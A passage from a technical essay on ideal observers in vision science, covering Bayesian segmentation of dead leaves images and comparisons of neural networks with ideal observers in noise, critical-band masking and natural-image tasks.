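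The last quantity to compute is the probability that a leaf covers exactly a given group of pixels. A circular leaf of radius r does so if its centre is within r of every pixel in the group and further than r from every other uncovered pixel. Centres are uniformly distributed, so the probability for a given radius is proportional to the area of the region that meets these conditions. The observer then averages over the radius, using the r⁻³ density.

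The average has an exact solution because the region's boundary consists of circular arcs. As the radius r grows, the arrangement of the arcs can change only when r reaches half the distance between two pixels or the radius of the circle through three pixels. Between those values, the area follows a formula that can be integrated. For leaves of other shapes, one can approximate the area by counting the permitted centres on a fine grid.

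The prior rules out some partitions. In a square of four pixels, for example, two leaves can't each have one diagonal pair. The squared distances from any point in the plane to opposite corners of a square have the same sum for both diagonals, so a circle that covers both ends of one diagonal must cover at least one end of the other. An observer that used only colour would choose this impossible partition whenever the colours matched along the diagonals.

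### The likelihood comes from colour

Suppose the images are grey. The colours of the leaves follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ_c, and the noise on each pixel is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ_t. Every pixel then has variance σ_c² + σ_t². Two pixels on the same leaf share its colour, so their covariance is σ_c², while pixels on different leaves are independent. The likelihood of a partition is the product of one multivariate normal density per leaf. For colour images with independent channels, the observer also multiplies the likelihoods across channels.

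The likelihood does not depend on the image's geometry, so shuffling the pixels' positions would not change it, provided that each pixel stayed in the same group.

In the nine-pixel example, the true partition had both the highest likelihood and the highest posterior. The partition with the second-highest likelihood treated one pixel as a separate leaf, because noise had made that pixel rather different from its neighbours. This partition had only the sixth-highest posterior, because under the prior a leaf is unlikely to cover only one pixel while hiding part of another leaf.

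Choosing the most probable partition treats all wrong partitions as equally bad. To decide only whether two pixels belong to the same leaf, the ideal observer should instead add up the posterior probabilities of all partitions that group them together.

### Two pixels, worked through

Two pixels have only two partitions, "same leaf" and "different leaves", so the calculation fits on a page. Let every leaf have radius 1 and the pixels be 1 apart.

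A leaf covers both pixels if its centre lies in the lens where two circles of radius 1 overlap. The area of the lens is 2π/3 − √3/2 = 1.228. A leaf covers at least one pixel if its centre lies anywhere in the two circles, whose combined area is 2π − 1.228 = 5.055. The prior probability of a shared leaf is therefore

p(same) = 1.228 / 5.055 = 0.24

Now let the grey values be 0.475 and 0.525, with μ = 0.5, σ_c = 0.1 and σ_t = 0.05. Each pixel has variance 0.0125, and on a shared leaf the covariance is 0.01. The ratio of the two normal densities is

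p(s | same) / p(s | different) = (0.0125 / 0.0075) × e^(−0.2) ≈ 1.36

The first factor favours a shared leaf because shared leaves produce similar values more often. The second penalises the difference of 0.05. The posterior odds are (0.243 / 0.757) × 1.36 = 0.44, so the posterior probability of a shared leaf is about 0.30.

A likelihood-only observer, which treats both partitions as equally common, answers "same", but the full observer answers "different". Such a pair of pixels can therefore help distinguish a model that groups by colour from one that also uses geometry.

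One such pair isn't enough. A model that ignores geometry would also answer "different" if it were strict about how closely colours must match. The remedy is to keep the grey values fixed and change the distance between the pixels:

| Distance between pixels | Prior for "same" | Posterior for "same" | Likelihood-only answer | Full observer's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.78 | same | same |
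| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.60 | same | same |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | same | different |
| 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.10 | same | different |

The full observer's answer changes at a distance of about 0.65, but a model that uses only colour must give the same answer at every distance, however strict its criterion.

There is more to the colour evidence than similarity. Suppose the grey values are 0.675 and 0.725, which differ by the same 0.05 but are both unusually bright. The likelihood ratio rises from 1.36 to about 5.7, because two separate leaves are seldom both so bright. Even at a distance of 1, the posterior for a shared leaf is now 0.64. A model that only subtracts one pixel from the other would miss this. Pitkow gives the posterior for an observer limited in this way, which receives only the difference Δ:

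p(different | Δ) = 1 / (1 + k e^(−βΔ²))

The constants k and β depend on the spacing, the contrast and the noise. In the example, k is about 0.72 and β is 80. For the original pair, this observer gives a probability of 0.37 instead of 0.30 that both pixels are on the same leaf. The probability is higher because the observer lacks the information that both pixels have an ordinary brightness, which two separate leaves could easily have by chance.

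Across all the pairs that the model generates at a distance of 1, the full observer is right about 77% of the time and the likelihood-only observer about 62%. A prior-only observer, which always answers "different" without looking at the image, is right 76% of the time. A network could therefore come within about one percentage point of the ideal observer on this task while ignoring its input.

### How the observers perform

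The Darmstadt researchers tested the full, prior-only and likelihood-only observers on larger patches, along with an observer that picks a partition at random. They generated 108 datasets, each with 1,000 patches cut from colour images of 128 × 128 pixels. The datasets covered three levels of texture (σ_t of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1, with σ_c fixed at 0.1) and four ranges of leaf radius (4–8, 8–12, 12–16 and 4–16 pixels). They otherwise differed only in patch size and shape.

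An answer counted as correct only if the whole partition was right. By this standard, random choice is right half of the time for two pixels, once in 15 times for four pixels and once in 21,147 times for nine. The other three observers did far better than this, and the full observer consistently did best. The effects of the image settings were much as the formulas imply:

| Observer | More texture | Larger leaves | Larger patches |
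|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Worse | Better | Worse, especially if elongated |
| Prior only | No effect | Better | Worse as the longest side grows |
| Likelihood only | Worse | No effect | Worse with more pixels, whatever their layout |

The full observer performed similarly to the likelihood-only observer when the images had little texture. A lot of texture made colour less informative, and the full observer's performance moved closer to the prior-only observer's.

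The prior-only observer does not use the image, so it gives the same answer for every patch of a given shape and range of leaf sizes. It improved with larger leaves mainly because more patches lay entirely within one leaf. According to the formula for leaf probabilities, two adjacent pixels share a leaf 79% of the time with the smallest leaves and 91% with the largest. High accuracy on large leaves may therefore mean only that a model has learned to answer "one object".

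The researchers also scored the observers with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how much two partitions agree on which pairs of pixels belong together. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical partitions, so a nearly correct answer gets credit. The full observer maximises the chance of getting the whole partition right, which may not give the highest possible index. Strictly speaking, anyone scoring a network with this index should derive a different ideal observer for it.

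The effect of texture suggests how a shortcut could arise. If a network were trained only on patches with little texture, grouping by colour would be almost optimal, and an ordinary test on more such patches would reveal no problem. On patches with a lot of texture, colour grouping would do much worse than the full observer's rule. It would then be a shortcut by the definition used here, even though colour is a legitimate cue that comes from the objects themselves. This is an inference from the observers' scores, and only an experiment could show whether a network would learn to group by colour.

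### Why the exact calculation stops at ten pixels

To find the most probable partition, the observer has to consider all of them. The number of ways to divide n pixels into groups is known as the Bell number, and it grows faster than exponentially:

| Pixels | Possible partitions |
|---|---|
| 4 | 15 |
| 9 | 21,147 |
| 10 | 115,975 |
| 16 | about 10¹⁰ |
| 100 | about 4.7 × 10¹¹⁵ |

The 100 pixels in the last row would make an image of only 10 × 10 pixels. On the Darmstadt researchers' workstation, the computation for nine pixels took 15 minutes. They estimate that ten pixels would take about 20 hours, which is 80 times as long, although there are only 5.5 times as many partitions. This is partly because a 3 × 3 grid has symmetries that save work, and an arrangement of ten pixels has fewer. The partitions of a 4 × 4 grid would not fit in the computer's 32 GB of memory.

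Pitkow put the practical limit at around a dozen pixels in 2010, and faster computers have not helped much since, because each extra pixel at this size multiplies the number of partitions by more than five. The prior probability of the most probable partition also falls, from about 0.6 for two pixels to 0.16 for a 2 × 2 grid and only 0.005 for a 3 × 3 grid. The researchers warn that with probabilities this small, numerical errors could hide the true best answer.

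The limit is less severe than it sounds. The prior depends on the arrangement of the pixels and the sizes of the leaves but not on the colours, so it has to be calculated only once for a given grid. After that, the observer can process thousands of patches. The pixels also don't have to be adjacent, so a researcher can ask whether two distant points in a large image belong to the same leaf.

However, the observer is then ideal only for someone who sees just those two points. A network that receives the whole image can follow the borders between the points, so it might well beat the observer without using a shortcut. For a fair comparison, the network should see only the pixels that the observer sees. Larger images need approximations, such as moving a 3 × 3 window across the image and combining the results, or searching among similar partitions instead of listing them all. The Darmstadt researchers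 suggest both approximations but haven't tested them.

### Nobody has yet tested a network against it

No published study appears to compare a neural network with this observer. *Ideal Observer for Segmentation of Dead Leaves Images* mentions deep networks only as a possible future comparison. Engineers have trained networks on dead leaves images, with promising results compared with other synthetic training data. Pitkow also cites networks trained on such images that made errors resembling human visual illusions. Neither finding shows how close a network comes to the ideal observer or which cues it uses.

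A researcher could easily train a network on small patches, then select new patches on which the full and likelihood-only observers disagree, and count how often the network matches each. Changing the distances between pixels while keeping their colours would show whether the network uses geometry. Training one network on low-texture patches and another on mixed-texture patches would show whether the training set determines which observer the network matches.

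It might be possible to plant a dataset regularity and still have an exact observer. The theory requires the leaves to be independent of each other, but the features of a single leaf can be related. For example, leaves on the left of the image could tend to be darker. One observer would include this link and another would leave it out, which would provide the full and structure-only observers that are hard to get for photographs. The Darmstadt researchers mention links between position and colour as a possible extension but have not derived the observer. The calculation would be harder because colour would then give information about where a leaf is centred, and the prior and likelihood would no longer separate so neatly.

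### From circles to photographs

The best evidence that we can learn about photographs from ten pixels of overlapping circles comes from contours. For the task described earlier, in which people judged whether two pieces of contour belonged together, Geisler and colleagues had measured the relevant probabilities in natural images whose objects people had outlined by hand. Pitkow calculated the same probabilities from the dead leaves model, for pairs of edges at various distances and angles. His first attempt failed because he counted two edges as related whenever some object was visible at both. Two unrelated objects often have the same background, so this made a shared cause more likely for every pair. When he also required the shared object to be in front, the pattern closely resembled the one measured in natural images.

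This is encouraging, because nobody had fitted the model to those measurements. It suggests that some of what an observer needs to know about contours follows from occlusion alone. But the comparison was by eye, and the measurements came from pictures of foliage, which resembles the dead leaves model more closely than most natural scenes do.

The dead leaves model omits most of what makes photographs difficult. Each leaf is a circle of a single colour, with independent noise at each pixel. Real surfaces have shading, shadows and patterned textures, so neighbouring pixels on one surface are related in ways that the likelihood doesn't capture. The model also places objects independently, whereas real cups stand on tables and real cows stand on grass. Because it has no object categories, it can't represent the link between cows and grass.

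We should therefore not expect a network trained on photographs to match this observer. If it groups pixels differently, it may be following the statistics of photographs correctly, or it may be handling an unfamiliar kind of image badly. The comparison makes most sense for networks trained on dead leaves images. It could show whether these networks tend to rely more on colour than on geometry when both are useful, and whether the method of comparing networks with several observers works. Finding out whether the same networks behave similarly on photographs would require separate evidence.

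An alternative is to start from photographs and give up exactness. Vacher, Mamassian and Coen-Cagli (2018), in *Probabilistic Model of Visual Segmentation*, describe each pixel by its colour and by the responses of filters for four orientations. They assume that the pixels of each segment follow a Student-t distribution, which resembles a normal distribution but has heavier tails, as natural images do. The model alternates between assigning pixels to segments and re-estimating the statistics of each segment. Its prior favours compact regions. At each step, the prior probability that a pixel belongs to segment k becomes

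p_k = (s² × τ_k + m_k) / (s² + 1)

Here τ_k is the current probability for the pixel, m_k is the average probability among its neighbours, and s² measures how much the neighbours vary. The pixel's probability depends mostly on its neighbours when they agree, and more on its own features when they don't.

Vacher and colleagues tested four versions on the Berkeley Segmentation Dataset, a collection of photographs that people have divided into segments by hand. They scored each by its agreement with the human segmentations, again using the adjusted Rand index:

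| Segmentation by | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
| Normal distribution, no neighbour prior | 0.171 |
| Normal distribution, neighbour prior | 0.246 |
| Student-t distribution, no neighbour prior | 0.414 |
| Student-t distribution, neighbour prior | 0.461 |
| People | 0.700 |

The heavy tails improved the score much more than the prior did. With normal distributions, a few unusual pixels stretched one segment until it covered most of the image. The dead leaves observer also assumes normally distributed colours and noise, so applying it directly to photographs could be misleading. A good network could look bad when compared with an observer built from the wrong statistics.

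The best version still fell well short of people, even though the researchers chose the number of segments that gave it the highest score, so it is not an ideal observer for this task. Its prior makes neighbouring pixels more likely to share a segment but doesn't include occlusion or depth. The Berkeley photographs also have no correct segmentation to compare it with. The comparison is with what other people drew, and people disagree about how finely to divide a scene, whereas the program that generates a dead leaves image records which leaf each pixel belongs to.

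*A probabilistic model of visual segmentation explains early visual cortical dynamics* (Biswas and Coen-Cagli, 2026) describes a later version of the model with richer features, taken from convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. This version is used to predict how neurons in the visual cortex respond over time. Using these features is reasonable for neuroscience, but it would be awkward in a test for shortcuts. If the network has discarded shape and kept texture, for instance, an observer built on its features will have the same weakness, and comparing the observer with the network may not reveal it.

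Computer-generated scenes are a compromise between images of circles and photographs. Martin and Wallis, in *Synthetic Scene Generation for Evaluating Visual Feature Contributions to Segmentation Decisions*, argue that natural images are hard to label by hand and give experimenters little control over which cues are available. *Controlled Synthetic Environments Studying Mid Level Vision* (2025) describes scenes made with the 3D program Blender, partly inspired by dead leaves images and intended for training and testing neural networks. The software records the true segments and the orientation of every surface, and researchers can change the objects' properties. However, such scenes have no formula for the prior, so a researcher would know the right answer for every pixel but would have to estimate how often the best possible observer could find it.

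## Neural networks measured against ideal observers in noise

Nobody has compared a network with the dead leaves observer, but researchers have compared networks with ideal observers on images with added noise. An ideal observer that has an exact copy of the pattern hidden in the noise needs only a short calculation, even for large images. In one such study, a network came within a few percent of the ideal observer's sensitivity. In another, networks had an efficiency below one in ten thousand. Most of this difference probably comes from what the networks were trained on and what information the ideal observers were given.

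### Known patterns in photon noise

Reith and Wandell (2020), in *A Convolutional Neural Network Reaches Optimal Sensitivity for Detecting Some, but Not All, Patterns*, simulated a camera photographing a grey scene that either contained a faint pattern or was blank. Each pixel caught about 300 photons on average, and the number varied from picture to picture following the Poisson distribution, as photon noise does in real cameras. The observer had to decide whether the pattern was present. This is a "signal known exactly" task, because the pattern always has the same shape, position and contrast.

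Let αᵢ be the average photon count at pixel i when the pattern is absent, βᵢ the average when it is present, and Nᵢ the count in the picture. The noise at each pixel is independent, so the log-likelihoods add up, and the ideal observer computes

log-likelihood ratio = Σ [Nᵢ ln(βᵢ/αᵢ) − (βᵢ − αᵢ)]

If both cases are equally common, it answers "present" when the total is above zero. It needs no training.

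Adding up so many pixels makes the ideal observer remarkably sensitive. At low contrast its d′ is approximately

d′ = √(Σ (βᵢ − αᵢ)² / αᵢ)

For a wave pattern covering the camera's 238 × 238 pixels, this gives a d′ of 1.5 at a contrast of about 0.05%. At that contrast, the pattern adds only 0.15 photons to the average count at its brightest pixel, while the noise at each pixel has a standard deviation of 17 photons.

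Reith and Wandell compared this observer with ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network. They trained a new copy for every pattern at every contrast, using 300,000 simulated pictures, and tested it on 5,000 more. They also trained a linear support vector machine, a simpler classifier that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. They trained it on 10,000 pictures because its performance had levelled off by then.

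They defined sensitivity as 1 divided by the contrast needed for a d′ of 1.5. Sensitivities can be converted to efficiencies. When researchers measure thresholds, efficiency is the ideal observer's threshold energy divided by the real observer's, and energy is proportional to the square of contrast. Efficiency is therefore the square of the sensitivity ratio:

| Pattern | ResNet-18 sensitivity, as a share of ideal | ResNet-18 efficiency | Linear classifier sensitivity, as a share of ideal |
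|---|---|---|---|
| Waves | 97% | 0.94 | 37% |
| Faces | 94% | 0.89 | about a third |
| Repetitive textures | 82% | 0.67 | 36% |
| Irregular textures | about a third | about 0.1 | about a third |
| Wave with scrambled pixels | 30% | 0.09 | about 38% |

The textures came from cellular automata, which fill a grid of cells by repeatedly applying a fixed rule. Some rules produce patterns that settle into repetition, while others produce patterns that stay irregular.

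The network also matched the ideal observer when a small striped patch could appear in any of several places. With 16 possible places, both were about half as sensitive as with one. The linear classifier was only about a quarter as sensitive, unsurprisingly, since the best rule for this task is no longer a weighted sum of pixels.

The network needed between 100,000 and 300,000 training pictures to match the ideal observer on waves. Performance also depended on the network's design. Two older convolutional networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet, were only about half as sensitive to faces as the ideal observer. At the lowest contrasts, they performed at chance on waves that the ideal observer could sometimes detect. Reith and Wandell tuned training mainly for ResNet-18, so the older networks might do better with different settings.

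### Why scrambling hurts the network

Reith and Wandell scrambled the wave by moving its pixels to random positions. This didn't affect the ideal observer, because its log-likelihood ratio is a sum with one term per pixel, and the order of the terms doesn't matter. The observer has the scrambled pattern, so it applies each weight at the pixel's new position and gets the same total.

The network's first layer applies its filters to patches of 7 × 7 pixels. In a broad wave, all 49 pixels in a patch are about equally bright, so adding them up multiplies the signal by 49 but the standard deviation of the noise only by 7. This makes the pattern much easier to detect, and the same filter also works on other patches. After scrambling, each patch contains a random mixture of light and dark pixels that largely cancel out when added. Different weights could still extract the signal from any one patch,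 but each patch would need its own set, and a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere.

Reith and Wandell give a similar explanation. By their count, the ideal observer needs 256 × 256 × 2 weights, while the network's first layer has 7 × 7 × 64, or about 2% as many. The whole network has 11 million, so it isn't short of weights overall. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the size of the filters or letting the filters differ between positions.

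*Limitations of CNNs for approximating the ideal observer* (2020) reports a more general version of this result for a texture detection task. The study applied a reversible linear transformation to the images, which, like scrambling, mixes the pixel values without losing information. This cannot affect an ideal observer, but it pushed a convolutional network below ideal performance, even with many layers and large amounts of training data. A further transformation, which changed the correlations between pixels, improved the network's performance again. Compressing the images could also help the network, especially when it had few training examples, although compression can never help an ideal observer.

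The scrambling experiment reveals a preference built into the architecture rather than shortcut learning, although in both cases a network does well on one set of images and badly on another. A shortcut works on new images from the training distribution, but the network trained on scrambled waves did badly on new scrambled waves, so it had not learned a good rule. It also had no other cue to rely on, since the pattern was the only difference between the two kinds of picture.

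Such a preference could still affect which shortcuts a network learns. A compact watermark and the same watermark with its pixels scattered across the picture would be equally useful to an ideal observer, but a convolutional network would probably learn the compact one much more easily. This would fit Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks favour cues that are easy to extract, but Reith and Wandell did not test which of two available cues their network would use.

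### What near-ideal detection rules out

For the waves and faces, the high efficiencies in the table rule out any shortcut that uses only a small part of the pattern. According to the formula for d′, an observer restricted to a part with a fraction f of the pattern's energy can have an efficiency of at most f. The network must therefore have used at least about 89% of the energy of the faces, on average. It couldn't have done this by detecting only the eyes, for example, unless the eyes contained nearly all of the contrast. Total brightness wouldn't have helped either, because Reith and Wandell adjusted each face to keep the average brightness of the picture the same.

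This is a good example of a restricted observer in use, and it works because the researchers knew exactly what information the images contained.

However, each copy of the network learned to detect one fixed image, either a single face or a collage of nine, always in the same place. It hadn't learned what a face is. The ideal rule for this task is a template of that image, which could easily fail on a different face or on the same face moved to one side. If an engineer called the system a face detector, this rule would be a shortcut by the usual definition, even though the ideal observer uses it too. Near-ideal efficiency shows that the network solved the task the researchers set, which may be much narrower than the task's name suggests.

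The low scores are less informative, since internal noise can lower efficiency as much as ignoring most of the pattern does. Poor weights can also lower it. For a single known pattern, the ideal rule is a weighted sum of pixel values, which the linear classifier could in principle reproduce exactly. Its efficiency for waves was still only about 0.13, so it must have learned poor weights, which is a different problem from shortcut learning.

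### Critical-band masking

Recognising objects in photographs is much harder than detecting a known pattern, and researchers can't list everything in a photograph that is useful for the task. But they can use critical-band masking to find out which spatial frequencies matter. They add noise in one range of frequencies at a time and measure how much is needed to disrupt recognition. If a little noise is enough, the observer is sensitive to that range. Harvey Fletcher invented the method to study hearing, and vision scientists later used it to study how people read letters.

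In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) tested 14 people and 76 networks. They converted 1,100 ImageNet photographs to greyscale, reduced their contrast to 20%, and added noise at one of four strengths in one of seven octave-wide frequency bands (an octave is a doubling of frequency). The observers assigned each picture to one of 16 categories, such as bear, boat or clock. For each band, the researchers found the amount of noise that reduced accuracy to 50%. They fitted a bell-shaped curve to the results and took its width at half its height as the observer's bandwidth.

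People had a bandwidth of 1 octave, while the networks' bandwidths ranged from 2.3 to 6 octaves. Noise at some high and low frequencies therefore disrupted the networks but had little effect on people. Networks with narrower bands tended to classify objects by shape rather than texture, and bandwidth alone accounted for 29% of the variation in this tendency between networks.

The network with the widest band had undergone adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny changes designed to fool it. The band's width may be partly an artefact of the method. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, point out that such networks already do badly on low-contrast pictures. If a network's accuracy starts only slightly above 50%, a little noise at almost any frequency will push it below the threshold, making its band look wide. The original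 test also used only about 30 pictures for each combination of noise strength and frequency. Gavrikov and Keuper used all of ImageNet's validation images and all 1,000 categories, and measured accuracy relative to each network's score without noise.

In a comparison of 48 networks with the same architecture but different training, neither bandwidth nor shape bias was enough to predict how well a network would perform on new kinds of images. Many correlations from earlier studies disappeared when the architecture was held constant. A wide band is therefore poor evidence that a network will generalise badly, and even poorer evidence that it has learned a shortcut.

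The estimate of human bandwidth has also changed. In *Size-dependence of object recognition in natural scenes* (2026), Yancy, Subramanian and colleagues report about 1.5 octaves and find that the most important frequency depends on the size of the picture. By this estimate, the narrowest network in the 2023 study had only about one and a half times the human bandwidth.

Newer networks have narrowed the gap further. Darvishi-Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues (2024), in *VFA*, ran a similar test on more than 1,200 networks. Bands tended to narrow as networks got larger, and they were also narrower in networks trained on a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 categories. One version of BEiT-V2, a transformer-based image model, matched the human curve. A conference abstract by the same team, *When Machines Outshine Humans in Object Recognition, Benchmarking Dilemma* (2024), reports that many recent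 models do better than people in this kind of noise. The networks tested in 2023 had much wider bands than people, but that isn't true of networks in general.

People may not be the right standard. A wide frequency band could hurt a network by exposing it to more noise, or help it if the extra frequencies contain useful information. Comparing networks with people can't settle this, but comparing both with an ideal observer might.

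### Ideal observers for ImageNet

Anne Peiris, Jaykishan Patel and Richard Murray attempted this comparison in *Characterizing critical bands and absolute efficiency of neural networks using ideal observers*, a conference abstract from May 2026. They ran five ideal observers and 18 networks on ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 pictures in each of 1,000 categories. Each network came from a different family of architectures.

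The networks' critical bands were about two octaves wide on average. The ideal observers' bands were low-pass, with sensitivity to noise highest at the lowest frequencies and falling off as 1/f. Peiris and colleagues conclude that networks don't use the full range of informative frequencies. In a separate test with white noise, which has equal power at all frequencies, the networks' efficiency was only about 7 × 10⁻⁵.

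If this efficiency is a ratio of energies, as is usual for thresholds, the corresponding ratio of contrasts is its square root:

√(1 / 0.00007) ≈ 120

The networks would therefore need about 120 times as much contrast as the ideal observers to recognise the same pictures in the same noise.

How surprising this is depends on what information the ideal observers were given. The abstract doesn't specify this, and no full paper seems to have appeared yet. Nobody can derive the exact ideal observer for recognising a new picture of a dog, but the calculation is easy if the only possible pictures are the 50,000 in the validation set. The observer stores every picture with its label. For each category, it adds up the probabilities of getting the noisy image from each of the category's 50 pictures, then picks the category with the highest total.

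A rough calculation suggests that an observer of this kind could account for the result. If each picture has 224 × 224 pixels and the pictures are unrelated to each other, the observer could identify the correct one about half of the time even with noise around 50 times as strong as the picture, where strength is the standard deviation across pixels. A network with a contrast threshold 120 times higher would fail when the noise was a little under half as strong as the picture, which is plausible for a network that has never trained on noisy images. Real photographs resemble each other, so the true figures would be lower.

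The 1/f curve also fits. Suppose the observer compares the noisy image with its stored pictures using the rule that is ideal for white noise, and that the total noise power is the same in every band. An octave around frequency f contains a number of wave components proportional to f², so each one receives a share of the noise power proportional to 1/f². The differences between photographs also have power that falls roughly as 1/f². The variance that the noise adds to the comparison is therefore proportional to

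f² × (1/f²) × (1/f²) = 1/f²

and its standard deviation is proportional to 1/f. If this is how the observers worked, their curve reflects the ordinary spectrum of photographs. It wouldn't show that low frequencies are especially good for telling cows from horses.

Such an observer would not even be ideal for filtered noise. An observer that had both the exact pictures and the spectrum of the noise could largely ignore the noisy band and identify the picture from the other frequencies, so it would hardly have a critical band. Either the images contained some other noise, or the observers had some other limitation that the abstract leaves out.

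This account of the method is a guess, but it affects what "ideal" means. An observer that has the exact test pictures is ideal for identifying members of a fixed collection. It doesn't need to represent what dogs have in common, and on a new photograph of a dog it might do little better than chance. A network has to classify pictures it has never seen. If the guess is right, much of the network's apparent inefficiency would come from not having the test pictures in advance. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* makes a related point about people, who usually do much worse than ideal observers, partly because the ideal observer has been told how the images are generated.

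The same consideration helps reconcile the two studies. Reith and Wandell trained their network on 300,000 noisy pictures, some blank and some containing the single pattern it had to detect, so it had a fair chance to learn what the ideal observer was given. Standard ImageNet networks have never seen the validation pictures, and many have had little or no training on heavy noise. The gap between an efficiency of 0.94 in one experiment and 0.00007 in the other therefore doesn't mean that ResNet-18 is thousands of times better than the networks that Peiris and colleagues tested.

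### Shortcuts and frequency bands

A network that used a shortcut could easily have produced the numbers in the ImageNet study. Noise would disrupt both a network that recognises cows by their bodies and one that recognises them by the grass. Both might have a critical band two octaves wide, because animals and grass each have detail at many scales. Both would be far less efficient than an observer with the exact pictures. That observer would use the grass too, since it helps to tell one stored picture from another. A critical band describes the scale of the information a network uses, but not where in the picture it comes from or whether it belongs to the object.

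A network can also have low efficiency in noise for reasons unrelated to its choice of cue. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) tested ResNet-50 networks on five image collections, including pets, cars and birds, and found that networks with larger first-layer filters or lower-resolution input were more accurate when Gaussian noise was added. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, the noise energy passing through the first layer falls with the square of the filter's width. A small design change can therefore raise a network's efficiency without changing whether it relies on the animal or the grass.

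Researchers can also study frequencies by removing them instead of covering them with noise. De Cesarei, Cavicchi and colleagues (2021), in *Do Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Use Visual Information Similarly*, asked 14 people and four convolutional networks whether pictures contained animals or vehicles. Some pictures had only low frequencies and some had only high ones. In others, the researchers disturbed the phase, which determines how the waves line up to form edges and shapes. The networks had learned from ImageNet and then from 3,130 intact pictures of animals and vehicles.

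People and networks differed most on the pictures with only high frequencies, which look like faint outlines. The networks did poorly on these, and their answers to individual pictures also agreed less with people's. Whitening the pictures, which makes the amplitude more equal across frequencies, improved the networks' performance. Whitening adds no information, so the outlines must already have contained at least some of what the networks needed. Their poor performance therefore doesn't show that they relied on coarse blobs of colour and couldn't recognise an outline. Like scrambling, whitening is a reversible change to the image, and it made a large difference to the networks that it wouldn't make to an ideal observer.

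*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) reports that blurring the test images, without retraining, made most models' errors considerably more consistent with people's. The study suggests that this is because human eyes and early visual processing also remove fine detail, at least when a picture appears for only 200 milliseconds. If so, some of the difference between people and networks arises because networks receive detail that people don't. As with the retina in the missing-pixel experiment, a fair comparison requires an observer that has the same input.

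Band masking could detect a shortcut if the shortcut and the scene structure occupied different frequencies. The metal token on the pneumonia scans, for example, is small and sharp, while some signs of disease may be broad and cloudy. Researchers could build a structure-only observer from scans with the token removed and measure how much high-frequency noise reduces its accuracy. If the same noise reduced a network's accuracy far more, while lower-frequency noise had little effect, they could reasonably suspect that the network relies on the token. They would still have to rule out a general sensitivity to high-frequency noise, for instance by testing the network on scans without a token. Neither Reith and Wandell nor Peiris and colleagues included a competing cue, so their experiments couldn't have shown whether a network relies more on a shortcut than on scene structure.

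## Ideal observers estimated from natural images and measured scenes

An ideal observer for a known pattern in noise requires a copy of the pattern, and one for dead leaves images requires the probabilities used to generate them. Neither is available for a photograph of a forest or a street. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* explains that ideal observers have typically relied on simple models of images because realistic ones didn't exist. Researchers can instead estimate an ideal observer from examples by collecting many natural images for which they know the correct answer, such as the orientation of a surface, and measuring which image features go with which answers.

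Johannes Burge's 2020 review, *Image-Computable Ideal Observers for Tasks with Natural Stimuli*, covers several observers of this kind. Its definition of an ideal observer allows for physical and biological constraints, so the observer may have to work with the blurred image that a human eye forms.

Burge and Geisler (2014) built such an observer for binocular disparity, the difference between the two eyes' images that provides information about depth. They followed four steps:

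1. Model how the photoreceptors respond to natural images.
2. Learn the filters that are most useful for the task.
3. Work out how to combine the filters' responses so that the result depends on disparity and as little as possible on anything else, such as texture.
4. Read out the best estimate.

### Learning the most useful filters

A filter is a set of weights, one for each pixel. Its response to an image is the sum of the pixel values, each multiplied by its weight. Eight filters reduce an image of 100 × 100 pixels from 10,000 numbers to eight, which makes its statistics much easier to measure if the filters are well chosen.

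Geisler, Najemnik and Ing (2009) proposed choosing the filters that allow a Bayesian ideal observer to perform a given task most accurately, a method that became known as accuracy maximization analysis. Standard methods such as principal component analysis instead choose filters that capture as much of the variation between images as possible, whatever the task. Most of that variation may be irrelevant to a particular task, such as estimating how fast something is moving.

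*Accuracy Maximization Analysis for Sensory-Perceptual Tasks* (Burge and Jaini, 2017) describes how the method works. The researcher supplies training images labelled with the correct answers, a starting set of filters, a model of the noise in the filters' responses, and a loss for each kind of error. The computer calculates the average loss of the best estimates these filters allow, adjusts the filters to reduce it, and repeats until the loss stops falling.

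For filter responses R, the posterior probability of an answer X is

p(X | R) = (sum of p(R | image) over training images with answer X) / (sum of p(R | image) over all training images)

Suppose the training set has four images, two at a slow speed and two at a fast one. The responses have likelihoods of 0.3 and 0.1 under the slow images and 0.05 under each of the fast ones. The probability of the slow speed is then (0.3 + 0.1) / (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 80%. The training set also determines the prior, because a speed with more images contributes more terms to the sums.

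This calculation compares every training image with every other, so its computing time grows with the square of the number of images. Burge and Jaini reduced this time by adjusting the filters on small batches of images. The search can still settle on filters that no small change would improve but that aren't the best possible, so they recommend precautions such as starting from several random sets of filters. The method also requires images with equalised contrast, so it is unsuitable for tasks that depend mainly on image intensity.

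### The speed observer

Burge and Geisler (2015), in *Optimal speed estimation in natural image movies predicts human performance*, built an observer that estimates how fast an image is moving across the retina. They needed movies with exactly known speeds, so they pasted patches of natural photographs onto flat surfaces and moved the surfaces behind a stationary window one degree wide. Each movie lasted a quarter of a second, with speeds of up to 8 degrees per second to the left or right. They also averaged each frame vertically, leaving one dimension of space and one of time.

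The movies then passed through a model of the eye, which included the blur from its optics and the spacing and response time of its photoreceptors. Burge and Geisler added a little noise, so that the observer couldn't learn to use differences too faint for people to see. The response of a filter f to a movie's contrast signal c with noise n is

R = f · (c + n) / ‖c + n‖

where the division gives every movie the same overall contrast.

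Using more than eight filters added little information about speed. No single filter was a good indicator of speed, because its average response was close to zero at every speed and its individual responses varied a great deal with the texture in the photograph. Nearly all the information was in how the filters' responses varied together.

A simplified case with two filters shows how this is possible. Suppose each filter's response has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at two speeds, but the correlation between the responses is 0.8 at the slow speed and −0.8 at the fast one. Either response alone gives no information about speed. But if both responses equal 1, the slow speed is 85 times as likely as the fast one.

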